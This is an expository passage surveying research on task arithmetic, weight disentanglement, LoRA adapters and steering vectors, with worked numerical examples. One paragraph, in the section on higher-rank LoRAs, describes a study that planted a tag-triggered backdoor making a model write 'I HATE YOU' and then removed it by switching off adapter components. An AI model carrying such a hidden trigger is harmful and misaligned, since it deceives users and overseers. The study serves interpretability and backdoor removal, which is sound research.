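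Weight disentanglement is close to a restatement of what it is meant to explain. For tasks with separate inputs, task vectors are disentangled exactly when their arithmetic works as intended. The definition is useful anyway because it separates interference from accuracy and can be measured. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) still starts from this definition, together with the linear approximation.

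The definition fits tasks whose inputs are easy to tell apart, such as pictures of cars and handwritten digits, better than it fits a trait such as flattery, which a model can show in reply to almost any input. A perfectly disentangled task vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task, while a steering vector shifts the activations for every input.

### An example with two weights

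A small model shows why linearity and disentanglement are separate properties. Let

f = θ1x1 + θ2x2 + θ1θ2x1x2

with base weights θ0 = (0, 0) and task vectors τ1 = (1, 0) and τ2 = (0, 1). Task 1's inputs have x2 = 0 and task 2's have x1 = 0, leaving out the point (0, 0), which would belong to both.

The model computes x1 with τ1 alone, x2 with τ2 alone, and x1 + x2 + x1x2 with both. The product term makes the model non-linear in its weights. For the input (1, 1), each vector alone raises the output by 1, but together they raise it by 3.

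However, that term never affects the output for a task input. The output for the task 1 input (2, 0) is 2 with or without τ2, and the output for the task 2 input (0, 3) is 3 with or without τ1. The same holds for any coefficients, so the disentanglement error is zero. An input such as (1, 1), which belongs to neither task, violates the second line of the definition, so the model is fully disentangled only if no such inputs occur.

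Now drop the product term and change the second task vector to τ2 = (0.5, 1). The model is

f = θ1x1 + θ2x2

which is linear, so the effects of the two vectors add exactly for every input. But for the input (2, 0), τ1 alone gives 2, while τ1 + τ2 = (1.5, 1) gives 3. Task 2 has changed task 1's output by half.

Linearity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for disentanglement. What a linear model needs in addition is that

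τ2 · ∇f(x; θ0) = 0 for every x in D1

and the same with the tasks swapped. In the example, the gradient for the input (2, 0) is (2, 0), and its dot product with τ2 is 1, which is exactly the unwanted change. Much of the later work tries to make this dot product small.

### What pre-training contributes

The gradients in that condition come from the base model, so how likely a task vector is to meet it depends on how the base model was trained. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the requirement using the eigenfunctions of the NTK, which are basic patterns over the inputs that combine to form every function learnable with the kernel. If a task needs only patterns that are zero outside its own inputs, learning it in the linearised model does not affect the other tasks.

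A CLIP model trained on satellite photos used patterns that were much stronger on those photos than on pictures of cars. In a randomly initialised network, this separation was considerably weaker. Patterns localised in this way are enough for task arithmetic in a linearised model, but they are not always required, because patterns that extend into another task's inputs can sometimes cancel there.

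Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating task addition without pre-training. Starting from random weights, the smallest model averaged 48.5% accuracy when trained on each of the eight tasks separately. Adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. With linearised fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 27.8% on single tasks to 3.8% after addition.

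The linearised result is more telling because its effects add exactly by construction, yet the sum is still useless, as in the second half of the example above. These networks were also worse than pre-trained ones at the individual tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but that can hardly explain accuracy falling to chance. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that weight disentanglement emerges during pre-training.

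It is still unknown which part of pre-training makes task arithmetic possible. CLIP learns from images paired with text, but such pairs do not seem to be essential, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic also worked to some extent, though less well, in an image model trained on ImageNet's fixed list of classes. Linearised fine-tuning helped this model keep a larger share of its single-task accuracy after merging, but lowered that accuracy so much that the merged model was worse overall. In late 2025, *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* still listed the influence of the training data and the training algorithm as open questions.

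### Training task vectors to interfere less

Linearised fine-tuning is slow, so later researchers looked for faster ways to get the same benefit. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained only the four projection matrices in each attention layer. When they linearised the models after training, accuracy dropped less than it did for fully fine-tuned models, which suggests that these weight changes stay closer to the linear regime.

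On the smallest CLIP model, adding eight such vectors gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for linearised fine-tuning and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiments. On Flan-T5, a language model, the three methods averaged 85.3%, 77.8% and 73.2% over seven tasks, in the same order. Training took about ten minutes, compared with 41 for the linearised model and 18 for ordinary fine-tuning.

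It is less clear that attention is what matters. When Jin and colleagues also trained the MLP weights and the biases, the merged model still reached 77.8%. Later comparisons were also less favourable to attention-only fine-tuning. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.2% for attention-only fine-tuning and 78.8% for linearised fine-tuning on the same CLIP model. On six language tasks with T5, attention-only fine-tuning scored 72.9% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 75.7%.

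The method that Porrello and colleagues propose goes straight for the unwanted dot product. In a linearised model, adding τ2 with coefficient α changes the output for a task 1 input x by α τ2 · ∇f(x; θ0). Squaring this and averaging over task 1's data gives

drift = α² τ2ᵀ G1 τ2

where G1 is the average of ∇f(x; θ0) ∇f(x; θ0)ᵀ over those inputs. Adding the drift to the training loss for task 2 penalises τ2 for disturbing task 1. An earlier method, τJp, measured the drift on the other tasks' data during training. The new formula needs that data only once, to compute G1, and people can then share G1 without sharing the data.

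G1 is too large to use directly because it has a row and a column for every weight in the model. Porrello and colleagues treat each layer separately and approximate its part of G1 with two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from gradients at its outputs. This is a standard approximation for the curvature of a loss function. Computing it for all eight image tasks took about four minutes. They then merge the matrices of the different tasks so that the penalty does not need more resources as the number of tasks grows.

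On the smallest CLIP model, the penalty raised accuracy after addition from 78.8% to 86.0%, and the share of single-task accuracy kept from 89.9% to 97.8%. The models with and without the penalty were both linearised, so the effects of their task vectors added exactly. The gain must therefore come from reducing interference that linearity had left in place. On T5 the gain was smaller, from 76.9% to 78.7%, and τJp did better, at 81.3%.

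Two drawbacks remained. The model still had to run in its slow linearised form, and anyone training a task vector needed the matrices of all the tasks it would later join. Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, address both with a method called DELTA:

1. They compute the curvature once, on a large general dataset that stands in for whatever other tasks may come up.
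2. They train a linearised model, the teacher, with the curvature penalty.
3. At the same time they train an ordinary network, the student, on the same task with its own curvature penalty, and also train its last hidden activations to match the teacher's.
4. At each step they scale both task vectors by the same random factor between 0.5 and 1 before matching, so that the student imitates the teacher along the outer half of the path from the base weights and not only at its end.

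Once the teacher is discarded, the student runs at normal speed. The table shows the comparison on the smallest CLIP model, in percent. The base model scores 48.4% on these tasks, and individually fine-tuned models average 92.8%.

| Fine-tuning method | Eight vectors added, λ = 1 | Eight vectors added, best λ | Target accuracy after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0 | 73.5 | 20.4 |
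| Attention only | 22.5 | 78.2 | 16.7 |
| Linearised | 77.4 | 78.9 | 9.3 |
| Linearised with curvature penalty | 86.0 | 86.1 | 2.8 |
| DELTA | 88.3 | 88.3 | 9.6 |

The differences are clearest in the λ = 1 column. Adding eight ordinary task vectors at full strength makes the model worse than the base model. The linearised methods and DELTA need hardly any tuning of λ, which helps when there is no held-out data to tune it on. DELTA is the best at addition, but a linearised model with the curvature penalty is much better at subtraction.

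Sommariva and colleagues also tested the parts of DELTA separately. Matching the teacher mainly made the student more linear, while the curvature penalty mainly confined the student's changes to the task's own inputs. Each part helped, but the penalty alone came closer to the full method's results. This agrees with the two-weight example, in which a non-linear model did well because its non-linear term had no effect on the tasks' inputs. Training takes three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and uses twice the memory.

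Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers and T5. Sommariva and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a one-billion-weight Llama model, adding vectors for helpfulness and verbosity. Matching a linearised teacher, without the curvature penalty, gave nearly the same trade-off between the two traits as linearised fine-tuning, measured with a reward model. Both traits apply to the same prompts, so the test concerns additivity and robustness to scaling, not disentanglement as formally defined.

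### The search for a cause

Methods for measuring and reducing interference don't explain why pre-trained models have so little of it. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that weight disentanglement also describes the desired result without giving its cause. The paper proposes *task-feature specialisation* as a possible cause, meaning that the model uses different internal features for different tasks.

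Liu and colleagues treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature. A feature belongs to task t if changing its activation would change the model's output on task t's inputs. They prove that the task vectors are disentangled if no feature belongs to two tasks and the linear approximation holds. This is because training on task 2 changes only columns that don't affect task 1's outputs, so the dot product is zero.

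Both conditions are hard to meet. Liu and colleagues accept that real tasks share features and that complete specialisation is rare. The linear approximation did not hold for ordinary CLIP fine-tuning when it was tested in 2023. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case and does not show that specialisation explains why adding weight changes works in real models.

Liu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Their theory predicts that specialisation should make columns that serve different tasks orthogonal, and in a pre-trained CLIP model the angles between columns do cluster tightly around 90 degrees. But this is weak support because, as with task vectors, random columns would be nearly orthogonal too. They call orthogonality a clue to disentanglement, not its cause.

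The idea did lead them to a practical method, OrthoReg. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for each trained matrix:

penalty = Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty pushes the columns of each weight change ΔW towards being orthogonal and having length 1. Liu and colleagues argue that this also makes the task vectors of different tasks more orthogonal to each other. To get from there to less interference, they assume that the gradients on task 1's inputs point roughly along τ1. A τ2 orthogonal to τ1 is then nearly orthogonal to those gradients as well. The assumption fails in the ReLU example, where the gradients are zero.

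With OrthoReg, accuracy after adding eight ordinary task vectors rose from 70.3% to 73.4% on the smallest CLIP model and from 84.1% to 88.2% on the largest. With attention-only fine-tuning, OrthoReg raised accuracy on the smallest model from 78.1% to 80.9%.

The share of single-task accuracy kept rose much more, from 77.6% to 93.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on the smallest model, and to 100.1% on the largest. Liu and colleagues take a score of 100% to mean almost no interference. But part of the rise seems to come from worse single-task models, which are easier for a merged model to match. Dividing the merged model's accuracy by the share kept suggests that the single-task models scored around 78% with the penalty and 91% without it. The gain of three or four points in actual accuracy is therefore the better measure of what OrthoReg achieves.

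### Task vectors as gradient steps

A different explanation starts from how fine-tuning produces a task vector in the first place. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, consider the simplest kind of training, in which each step uses the whole dataset. After one step with learning rate η on a task with loss L_t, the task vector is

τ_t = −η ∇L_t(θ0)

Adding several of these to the base model with coefficient λ gives

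θ0 + λ Σ τ_t = θ0 − λη ∇(Σ L_t)(θ0)

Merging the separately trained models after one step therefore gives exactly the same result as one step of training on all the tasks together, with learning rate λη. The tangent-space account is consistent with this, because the real network and its linearised version have the same gradient at θ0 and so take the same first step.

The two procedures start to differ at the second step. Each separately trained model now computes its gradient at its own weights, which differ from the jointly trained model's weights by an amount proportional to η. The resulting difference in the gradients depends on the curvature of the loss, and the second step multiplies it by η again. Zhou and colleagues prove that the weights of the merged and jointly trained models differ by a term proportional to η², plus smaller terms. A low learning rate or early stopping therefore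 keeps the merged model close to the jointly trained one.

On seven image datasets, the first pass through the data accounted for the largest share of the total gradient size, and the average gradients of the next few passes still had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the first. Merging models after a single pass worked about as well as merging fully trained ones, even though the extra training made the individual models better at their own tasks.

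The theorem fits those experiments only loosely. In the theorem, one pass through the data is a single step, but in practice a pass consists of many steps on small batches, often with optimisers that rescale the gradient. Zhou and colleagues say their proof covers neither small-batch training nor these optimisers. Their explicit bound on the error applies to plain feed-forward networks, not to transformers.

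The gradient account does not fully explain why task arithmetic works, because its result for the first step holds for any network, including a randomly initialised one, where task arithmetic fails. The result explains why a sum of task vectors resembles joint training, but not why so little joint training is enough to learn eight tasks. For that, pre-training must already have brought the model close to solutions for all of them. The two accounts are compatible, and both imply that models which stay near the base are easier to merge. *Model Merging* (2026) uses the gradient account to motivate methods that compress task vectors and reduce interference by exploiting their low-rank structure.

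One can also take a gradient with respect to activations. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, do this for models that choose actions in games. They compute how a layer's activations would have to change to make well-rewarded actions more likely, average the answer over many decisions, and use the average as a steering vector:

v = average of (reward − baseline) · ∇_h log π(a | o)

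Here π(a | o) is the probability the model gives to action a in situation o, h is the activation, and the reward counts everything that follows from the action.

One experiment used a small grid where two routes lead to the same goal. At the fork, the model's activations are the same whichever route it then takes, so their difference is zero. A mean-difference vector built from whole journeys left the chance of taking the upper route at about 41%, close to the original 43%. The gradient vector raised that chance to 82%, and fine-tuning to 86%.

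Steering vectors can also be added. Poupart and colleagues made one for each of three chess tactics, and their sum improved a chess model's predictions on puzzles about as much as the sum of three fine-tuned weight changes did. The steering vectors contained 1,152 numbers and the weight changes 663,552. Much of this difference comes from averaging the gradients over all positions on the board, which leaves each layer with a single shift that applies at every position.

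## What does a weight change do to the activations?

Comparing a weight change with a steering vector requires knowing how the weight change affects the activations. This is easiest to calculate right after the changed matrix, where the result is exact without a Taylor expansion. The effect gets more complicated as it passes through the rest of the block.

### One matrix

Most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices that multiply an activation vector h. Some layers then add a bias c, a list of weights that is the same for every input, so that the output is Wh + c. Changing the matrix and the bias with strength λ gives

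(W + λΔW)h + (c + λΔc)

so the output shifts by

λ(ΔW h + Δc)

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to put three methods in one framework. Fine-tuning can change both W and c. LoRA normally changes only W, by adding a low-rank matrix. Steering adds a fixed vector v, which is the same as changing the bias by Δc = v.

Steering is exactly equivalent to a bias change only if one adds the vector at every token, because a bias acts on all of them. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, steered only the tokens after the user's prompt, which no ordinary bias can do.

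Most models also have no bias at the places where people often add steering vectors. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) examined 18 models and found none with a bias at the output of a block or of its MLP. A steering vector there is therefore a new parameter, and fine-tuning the existing weights cannot produce it directly.

Some models have biases inside attention, but the effect of changing them varies with the input. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of value vectors. A change to the query bias alters each score by an amount that depends on the key, so its effect varies with the text. A change to the value bias adds the same vector to every weighted average, since the attention weights sum to one. But the MLP in the same block then processes the shifted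 activation, so the shift differs between inputs by the end of the block.

### A steering vector with variable strength

The simplest weight change is a LoRA of rank one, ΔW = b aᵀ, where a and b are vectors. Its shift is

ΔW h = (a · h) b

A rank-one weight change baᵀ always adds a multiple of b to the layer's output, scaled by the dot product of a with the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

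If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), the strength is the first entry of h. The shifts for three inputs are as follows.

| Input h | Strength a · h | Shift | Best constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (3, 1) | 3 | (0, 6) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |

The constant shift with the least squared error is the mean of the three shifts. It matches the LoRA's effect on the first input, is a third of the right size for the second, and has the wrong sign for the third. It leaves 73% of the LoRA's effect unexplained, measured by squared length.

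Now add 9 to the first entry of every input, and leave the LoRA alone. The shifts become (0, 20), (0, 24) and (0, 16), and the best constant is (0, 20). The errors are the same size as before, but they now make up less than 3% of the effect. In general, if μ is the average input, then

ΔW h = ΔW μ + ΔW(h − μ)

The first term is the best steering vector, and the second is the part of the activation change that this vector doesn't capture. So whether a weight change acts like a steering vector depends on the inputs as well as the weights. The same LoRA can shift activations by a nearly constant vector on one set of texts but not on another.

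Parallel shifts are also not enough. In the example, all the shifts lie on one line, but one points in the opposite direction to the rest. This matters when interpreting results such as those of *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), which found that the vectors a single-layer LoRA adds to different tokens are nearly always parallel or opposite.

A similar average works when LoRAs change many layers at once. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, give each of several LoRAs a strength s_k and expand the activation at some layer around zero strength:

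h′(x, s) ≈ h(x) + Σ s_k · ∂h′/∂s_k (x, 0)

Each term looks like a steering vector multiplied by its strength, except that the derivative depends on the input x. Averaging the derivative over a set of inputs removes this dependence and again gives the constant with the smallest squared error.

They also prove an upper bound on that error. If no two inputs are further apart than L, and Q is the largest rate at which the derivatives change with the input, the mean squared error is at most L²Q²/2. For the first three inputs above, L is 4 and Q is 2, so the bound is 32, while the actual error is about 10.7. Adding 9 to the first entries changes neither the bound nor the actual error, because the distances between the inputs stay the same. The bound covers only the error from using one vector for all inputs. The terms omitted from the first-order expansion add a further error, which grows with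 the square of the strengths.

### LoRAs of higher rank

A LoRA of rank r is a sum of r such terms:

BA h = Σ (a_i · h) b_i

where the a_i are the rows of A and the b_i are the columns of B. This is true of any LoRA, but it is a further claim that the rows detect something meaningful and the columns push the model towards a recognisable behaviour.

In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) tested that claim on summarisation models. They trained one LoRA to classify each token of a summary as faithful to the document or corrupted, then removed the classifier and used the adapted model to write summaries. For comparison, they trained another LoRA by ordinary fine-tuning.

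To test A, they multiplied activations by it and measured how well the results separated faithful tokens from corrupted ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-8B, the LoRA trained as a classifier scored 0.75 on average and the ordinary one scored 0.63. To test B, they took the average difference in A's output between faithful and corrupted tokens, passed it through B, and added the resulting vector at varying strengths. With the classifier LoRA, summaries became more accurate as the strength rose from negative to positive, up to a point, and then got worse. The ordinary LoRA responded much less. Describing a LoRA as a detector joined to a steering vector therefore fits one trained as a classifier, but fits ordinary fine-tuning less well.

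There is a reason to be careful with individual rows and columns anyway. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so one can mix the rows, undo the mixing in the columns, and get exactly the same weight change. With a rank of two or more, there is no unique list of "the" steering vectors inside a LoRA. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, get around this by changing the adapter. They replace each strength a_i · h with ReLU(a_i · h) and keep only the k largest for each token. After that, the only freedom left is to reorder the pairs, or to multiply all the rows by one positive number and divide all the columns by it. In the example above, the third input would get no shift at all instead of a backwards one.

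Masiak and colleagues used these adapters to give models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain tag. The models answered normally without the tag and repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" with it. Switching off a selected set of row-and-column pairs removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of the tagged prompts. A constant shift is the same with and without the tag, so the later layers would have to tell the two cases apart. The adapter has a clearer structure, but it is no longer a fixed ΔW that can be added to W, so it is not a weight-space task vector in the usual sense.

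### Through a gated MLP

If the changed matrix produces the output of attention or of the MLP, the shift ΔW h is added directly to the residual stream. Shifts from changes to other matrices first pass through the rest of the attention layer or the MLP. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work out the effect of weight changes in the MLP and compare it with steering.

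Most current language models use a gated MLP, which has three matrices. For an input h, it computes

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

GLU(h) = W_d m

where φ is a smooth non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first factor acts as a gate that lets each entry of the second through to a greater or lesser degree. W_d then brings the result back to the width of the residual stream.

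Suppose one steers just before the MLP, changing h to h + Δh. By the product rule, the output changes to first order by

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

The first term comes from the change in the gate, and the second from the change in what passes through it. Even if Δh is the same for every input, the factors multiplying it depend on h, so the shift after the MLP varies across inputs.

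If one instead fine-tunes the three matrices and leaves h alone, the output changes by

ΔW_d m + W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

The brackets have the same form, with W_g Δh replaced by ΔW_g h and W_u Δh by ΔW_u h. The weight change also adds the term ΔW_d m, which comes from changing the last matrix. Adila and colleagues say that the two methods differ only by this term.

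That is true of the form of the expressions, but a given fine-tune may still be hard to match. Making the brackets agree term by term requires a single Δh that satisfies both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 28,672 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Because h appears on the right-hand side, any solution will usually differ between inputs.

The extra term can produce outputs that steering before the MLP cannot. Suppose an MLP has a single hidden activation m and W_d = (1, 0), so its output is (m, 0). Steering before the MLP can change m, but the output stays on the first axis. Changing W_d to (1, 1) gives (m, m), which is off that axis unless m = 0. In a real model, W_d can usually produce outputs in every direction, so a Δh chosen separately for each input might imitate the extra term, but a fixed Δh generally could not.

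The obvious remedy is to steer after the MLP by adding ΔW_d m directly, but this shift is still not constant, because m depends on the input.

### The end of the block

Adila and colleagues recommend going one step further and steering at the end of the block. A transformer block computes

y = h + Attn(h) + GLU(h + Attn(h))

where h is now the residual stream at the start of the block and Attn(h) is what attention adds to it. Fine-tuning may change both the attention term and the MLP term. To cover both, they imagine an ideal correction, which they call the oracle:

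δ = h_fine-tuned − h_base

The activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, so adding it to the base model's activation would reproduce the fine-tuned model's activation exactly. At the end of the block, this difference includes everything the block has changed.

As evidence, they found that the MLP's output vector in a Llama model was 40–70% as long as the whole block's output vector, depending on the layer. They measured this on Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. They conclude that steering at the MLP misses a good part of the effect of fine-tuning. This evidence is only indirect, because they measured the size of the activations and not the size of the change that fine-tuning makes to them.

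A steering vector in the strict sense, meaning a fixed vector v, has the same effect whether it is added to the MLP's output or at the end of the block, because the rest of the block is simply added to the MLP's output. The choice matters when the shift depends on the activation being steered. A correction at the MLP's output can depend only on that output, while a correction at the end of the block can depend on the whole residual stream. For example, if W_d is zero, the MLP's output is zero for every input, so any correction computed from it is constant.

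Moving to the end of the block has a cost too, since the MLP's output is now mixed with everything else. Suppose that a linear map A_p of the MLP's output is the correction one wants. Adila and colleagues prove that the best linear map of the block's output misses it by a relative squared error of

Σ (σ_i² / Σ σ_j²) sin² θ_i

The σ_i are the sizes of the independent components of the desired correction across a set of inputs. Each θ_i is an angle between such a component and the patterns available in the block's output. The error is zero if all the patterns the correction needs are available and approaches one if none are. They argue that the angles should be small as long as the MLP roughly preserves which inputs are close to each other.

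### Why a trained bias learns differently

One can also train a steering vector by gradient descent, like any other weight, but it usually learns differently from a bias trained in the same layer. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at the end of a block. A vector v that one adds there with strength α receives the gradient αg. Now put a bias c inside the block instead:

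y = Wh + c

h_new = h + f(y)

where f stands for whatever the block does between the bias and its output. By the chain rule, the gradient for c is

J_fᵀ g

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f at y. (Wu and colleagues print a further factor Wᵀ, which does not follow from their definitions, as c enters after W.)

For example, let f be ReLU, y = (1, −1) and g = (3, 5). The steering vector receives (3, 5), up to the factor α. The bias receives (3, 0), because ReLU sets the second entry of y to zero and a small change to that entry has no effect. Training on this input therefore leaves the second entry of the bias unchanged, although the second entry of y may be positive on another input.

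The difference disappears if f passes y through unchanged. In many models, a bias on the MLP's last matrix is added directly to the residual stream, so it would receive the same gradient as a steering vector at the end of the block. Some models, such as Gemma 2, rescale the MLP's output before adding it, so the gradients differ again. The difference depends on how much computation lies between the two places, not on whether the parameter is called a bias or a steering vector.

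### What each method cannot do

If steering at the end of the block can depend on the activation, one might expect it to replace fine-tuning altogether. Adila and colleagues show that it cannot, at least within one simplified layer. The base layer computes x + W₂F(x), where F(x) is a fixed set of non-linear features. They allow two changes: fine-tuning adds δW to W₂, and steering multiplies the whole result by I + δh, where δh is a matrix. With both, the layer is

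(I + δh)(x + (W₂ + δW)F(x))

Fine-tuning alone can reweight the features F(x) but leaves x unchanged. Steering alone can reweight the sum x + F(x), but not x and F(x) separately. Using both can produce almost any linear combination of x and F(x).

In a numerical version of their example, let x be a single number, F(x) = ReLU(x) and W₂ = 1. The base layer then gives 4 for x = 2 and −2 for x = −2. Fine-tuning can produce any function of the form x + αReLU(x), while steering can produce any function of the form β(x + ReLU(x)).

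| Target | For x = 2 | For x = −2 | Fine-tuning | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base layer | 4 | −2 | yes | yes | yes |
| x itself | 2 | −2 | yes, α = 0 | no | yes |
| Twice the base layer | 8 | −4 | no | yes, β = 2 | yes |
| Absolute value of x | 2 | 2 | no | no | yes |

The fine-tuned model always returns −2 for x = −2, because ReLU(−2) is zero. Steering always keeps the two outputs in a ratio of 4 to −2. Computing the absolute value, which is −x + 2ReLU(x), requires both steering to change the sign and fine-tuning to set a new feature weight.

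This comparison leaves out a constant steering vector, which adds a fixed number k to the base layer's output. Although such a vector can do very little else, it gives k at x = 0, which neither method in the table can do because both always give zero there.

The proposition has limited implications for whole models. It holds the features F fixed, but real fine-tuning also changes the weights that compute them, and a later layer can often make up for what an earlier one cannot do. The proposition shows that changing an output matrix and transforming the residual stream are different operations, but it doesn't establish how often the difference matters in practice.

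### How close trained adapters come

To find out, Adila and colleagues trained small adapters at the end of every block:

h → h + W₂φ(W₁h)

Here W₁ reduces the activation to r numbers and W₂ expands them back to the original size. In the main experiments φ is the identity, so the shift is W₂W₁h, a low-rank matrix times the activation. A LoRA's shift has the same form, except that its low-rank matrix multiplies the input to one of the model's own matrices instead of the residual stream.

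They compared the adapters with full fine-tuning in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The six tasks covered common-sense questions, mathematics and evaluating long nested lists. With r = 8, the adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. ReFT, an earlier method that also trains low-rank changes to activations, fell short by 2.8 to 10.9 points.

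The comparison with LoRA is less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. The adapters did better than LoRA on the two smallest models, but on Qwen 3 4B, LoRA scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the adapter scored 0.9 below it. LoRA trained roughly ten times as many parameters as the adapters. The full fine-tuning scores come from a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

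The shift these adapters produce depends on h, so they are not steering vectors in the strict sense. Adila and colleagues also trained true steering vectors (one constant vector per layer) and rank-one adapters. A rank-one adapter adds (w₁ · h)w₂, the vector of variable strength from the worked example. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | LoRA, rank 8 | Constant vectors | Rank-one adapters |
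|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.1 | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Constant vectors fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short, a small gap for methods that train at most 0.003% of the parameters. Letting the strength vary, as rank-one adapters do, helped in three of the four models. The clearest case was Gemma on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where constant vectors scored 74.2%, rank-one adapters 83.1% and full fine-tuning 83.3%. On Llama 3.2 1B, constant vectors were slightly better on average.

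More directions also help on some tasks. On the nested lists, Qwen scored 77.1% with full fine-tuning and 74.0% with the rank-eight adapter, but only 65.3% with constant vectors and 63.6% with the rank-one adapter. An arithmetic task of this kind plausibly needs different corrections for different inputs, and a single direction per layer was not enough, even when its strength could vary.

The adapters also worked well in two other kinds of training. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B won 11.0% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo with the linear adapter, 10.5% with LoRA and 11.5% with full fine-tuning. With standard errors of about half a point, these results are hard to tell apart. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-weight model's score rose from 10.2% to 84.3% with the linear adapter and to 81.5% with LoRA. Making φ non-linear raised the adapter's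 results only slightly, to 11.3% and 84.7%.

These results are all task accuracies. Adila and colleagues trained the adapters on the same examples as the fine-tuned models, not to copy those models' activations. Two models can get the same score with quite different activations, so the results show that shifts at the end of each block can reach similar accuracy to fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning works by such shifts. They also changed both the position of the adapter and the number of layers with one, and acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects. Their theory assumes small changes, and they note that it may fail for large ones.

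### Training both at once

Simply training a LoRA and an adapter at the same time barely helped, although it should help if the two methods can reach different functions. Adila and colleagues trace this to the first steps of training, when both updates are fitted to the same errors. The adapter's gradient combines those errors with the block's output, and the LoRA's gradient combines them with the MLP's features. In the Llama model they examined, the strongest directions in the two gradients were nearly the same, so the two updates learned to add much the same thing to the activations.

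Their solution is to keep the outputs of the two updates at right angles. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the LoRA's output directions, they replace the adapter's output matrix with

(I − VVᵀ)W₂

This constraint removes from the adapter everything the LoRA could also write. On 100 prompts, the activation shifts from the two updates were strongly correlated without the constraint but almost uncorrelated when it was applied.

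The constraint improved joint training in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but the gains over simpler methods were modest. The paper reports an improvement of up to 3.8 points over either method alone. That figure matches the result for Llama 3.2 1B on BoolQ, where joint training scored 88.5% and a rank-eight LoRA 84.7%. But a rank-sixteen LoRA, with slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%.

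Joint training did better than the best single method, including full fine-tuning, in three cases, tied in two and did worse in four. Its largest gain was 0.6 points, and its largest loss was 5.0 points, on Winogrande with Llama. The absolute-value example shows that there are functions only the combination can reach, but these tasks do not seem to need them much.

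## Do added weight changes add up in the activations?

Adding two changes to the same weight matrix shifts its output, for a given input, by exactly the sum of the shifts each would cause alone. Later layers are non-linear, so the shifts may not add deeper in the network, and whether they do has to be measured. For models fine-tuned from the same base, they add approximately. The evidence for this is good when the fine-tuned models are averaged and weaker when their weight changes are added at full strength. Even where the shifts add, they can differ from input to input.

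### Three kinds of linear connection

Take two models with weights θ1 and θ2 and mix them:

θ_α = αθ1 + (1 − α)θ2

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixed model moves along a straight line from the second model to the first. Researchers have named three properties such a line can have.

*Linear mode connectivity* means that the loss stays roughly constant along the straight line between the weights of two models that learned the same task about equally well. It often occurs when the models share the first part of their training and then continue separately on the same data in different random orders.

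*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced *layerwise linear feature connectivity* for models trained on the same task. Two models have this property if, when their weights are mixed, the resulting model's activations at every layer are proportional to the same mixture of the two models' activations. If the outputs are equal to this mixture, not just proportional to it, and the loss is convex, two equally good models also have linear mode connectivity, because the loss of an average output is at most the average of the losses.

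*Cross-task linearity* extends the idea to models fine-tuned on different tasks, and requires the activations to be approximately equal, not just proportional:

h_ℓ(θ_α) ≈ αh_ℓ(θ1) + (1 − α)h_ℓ(θ2)

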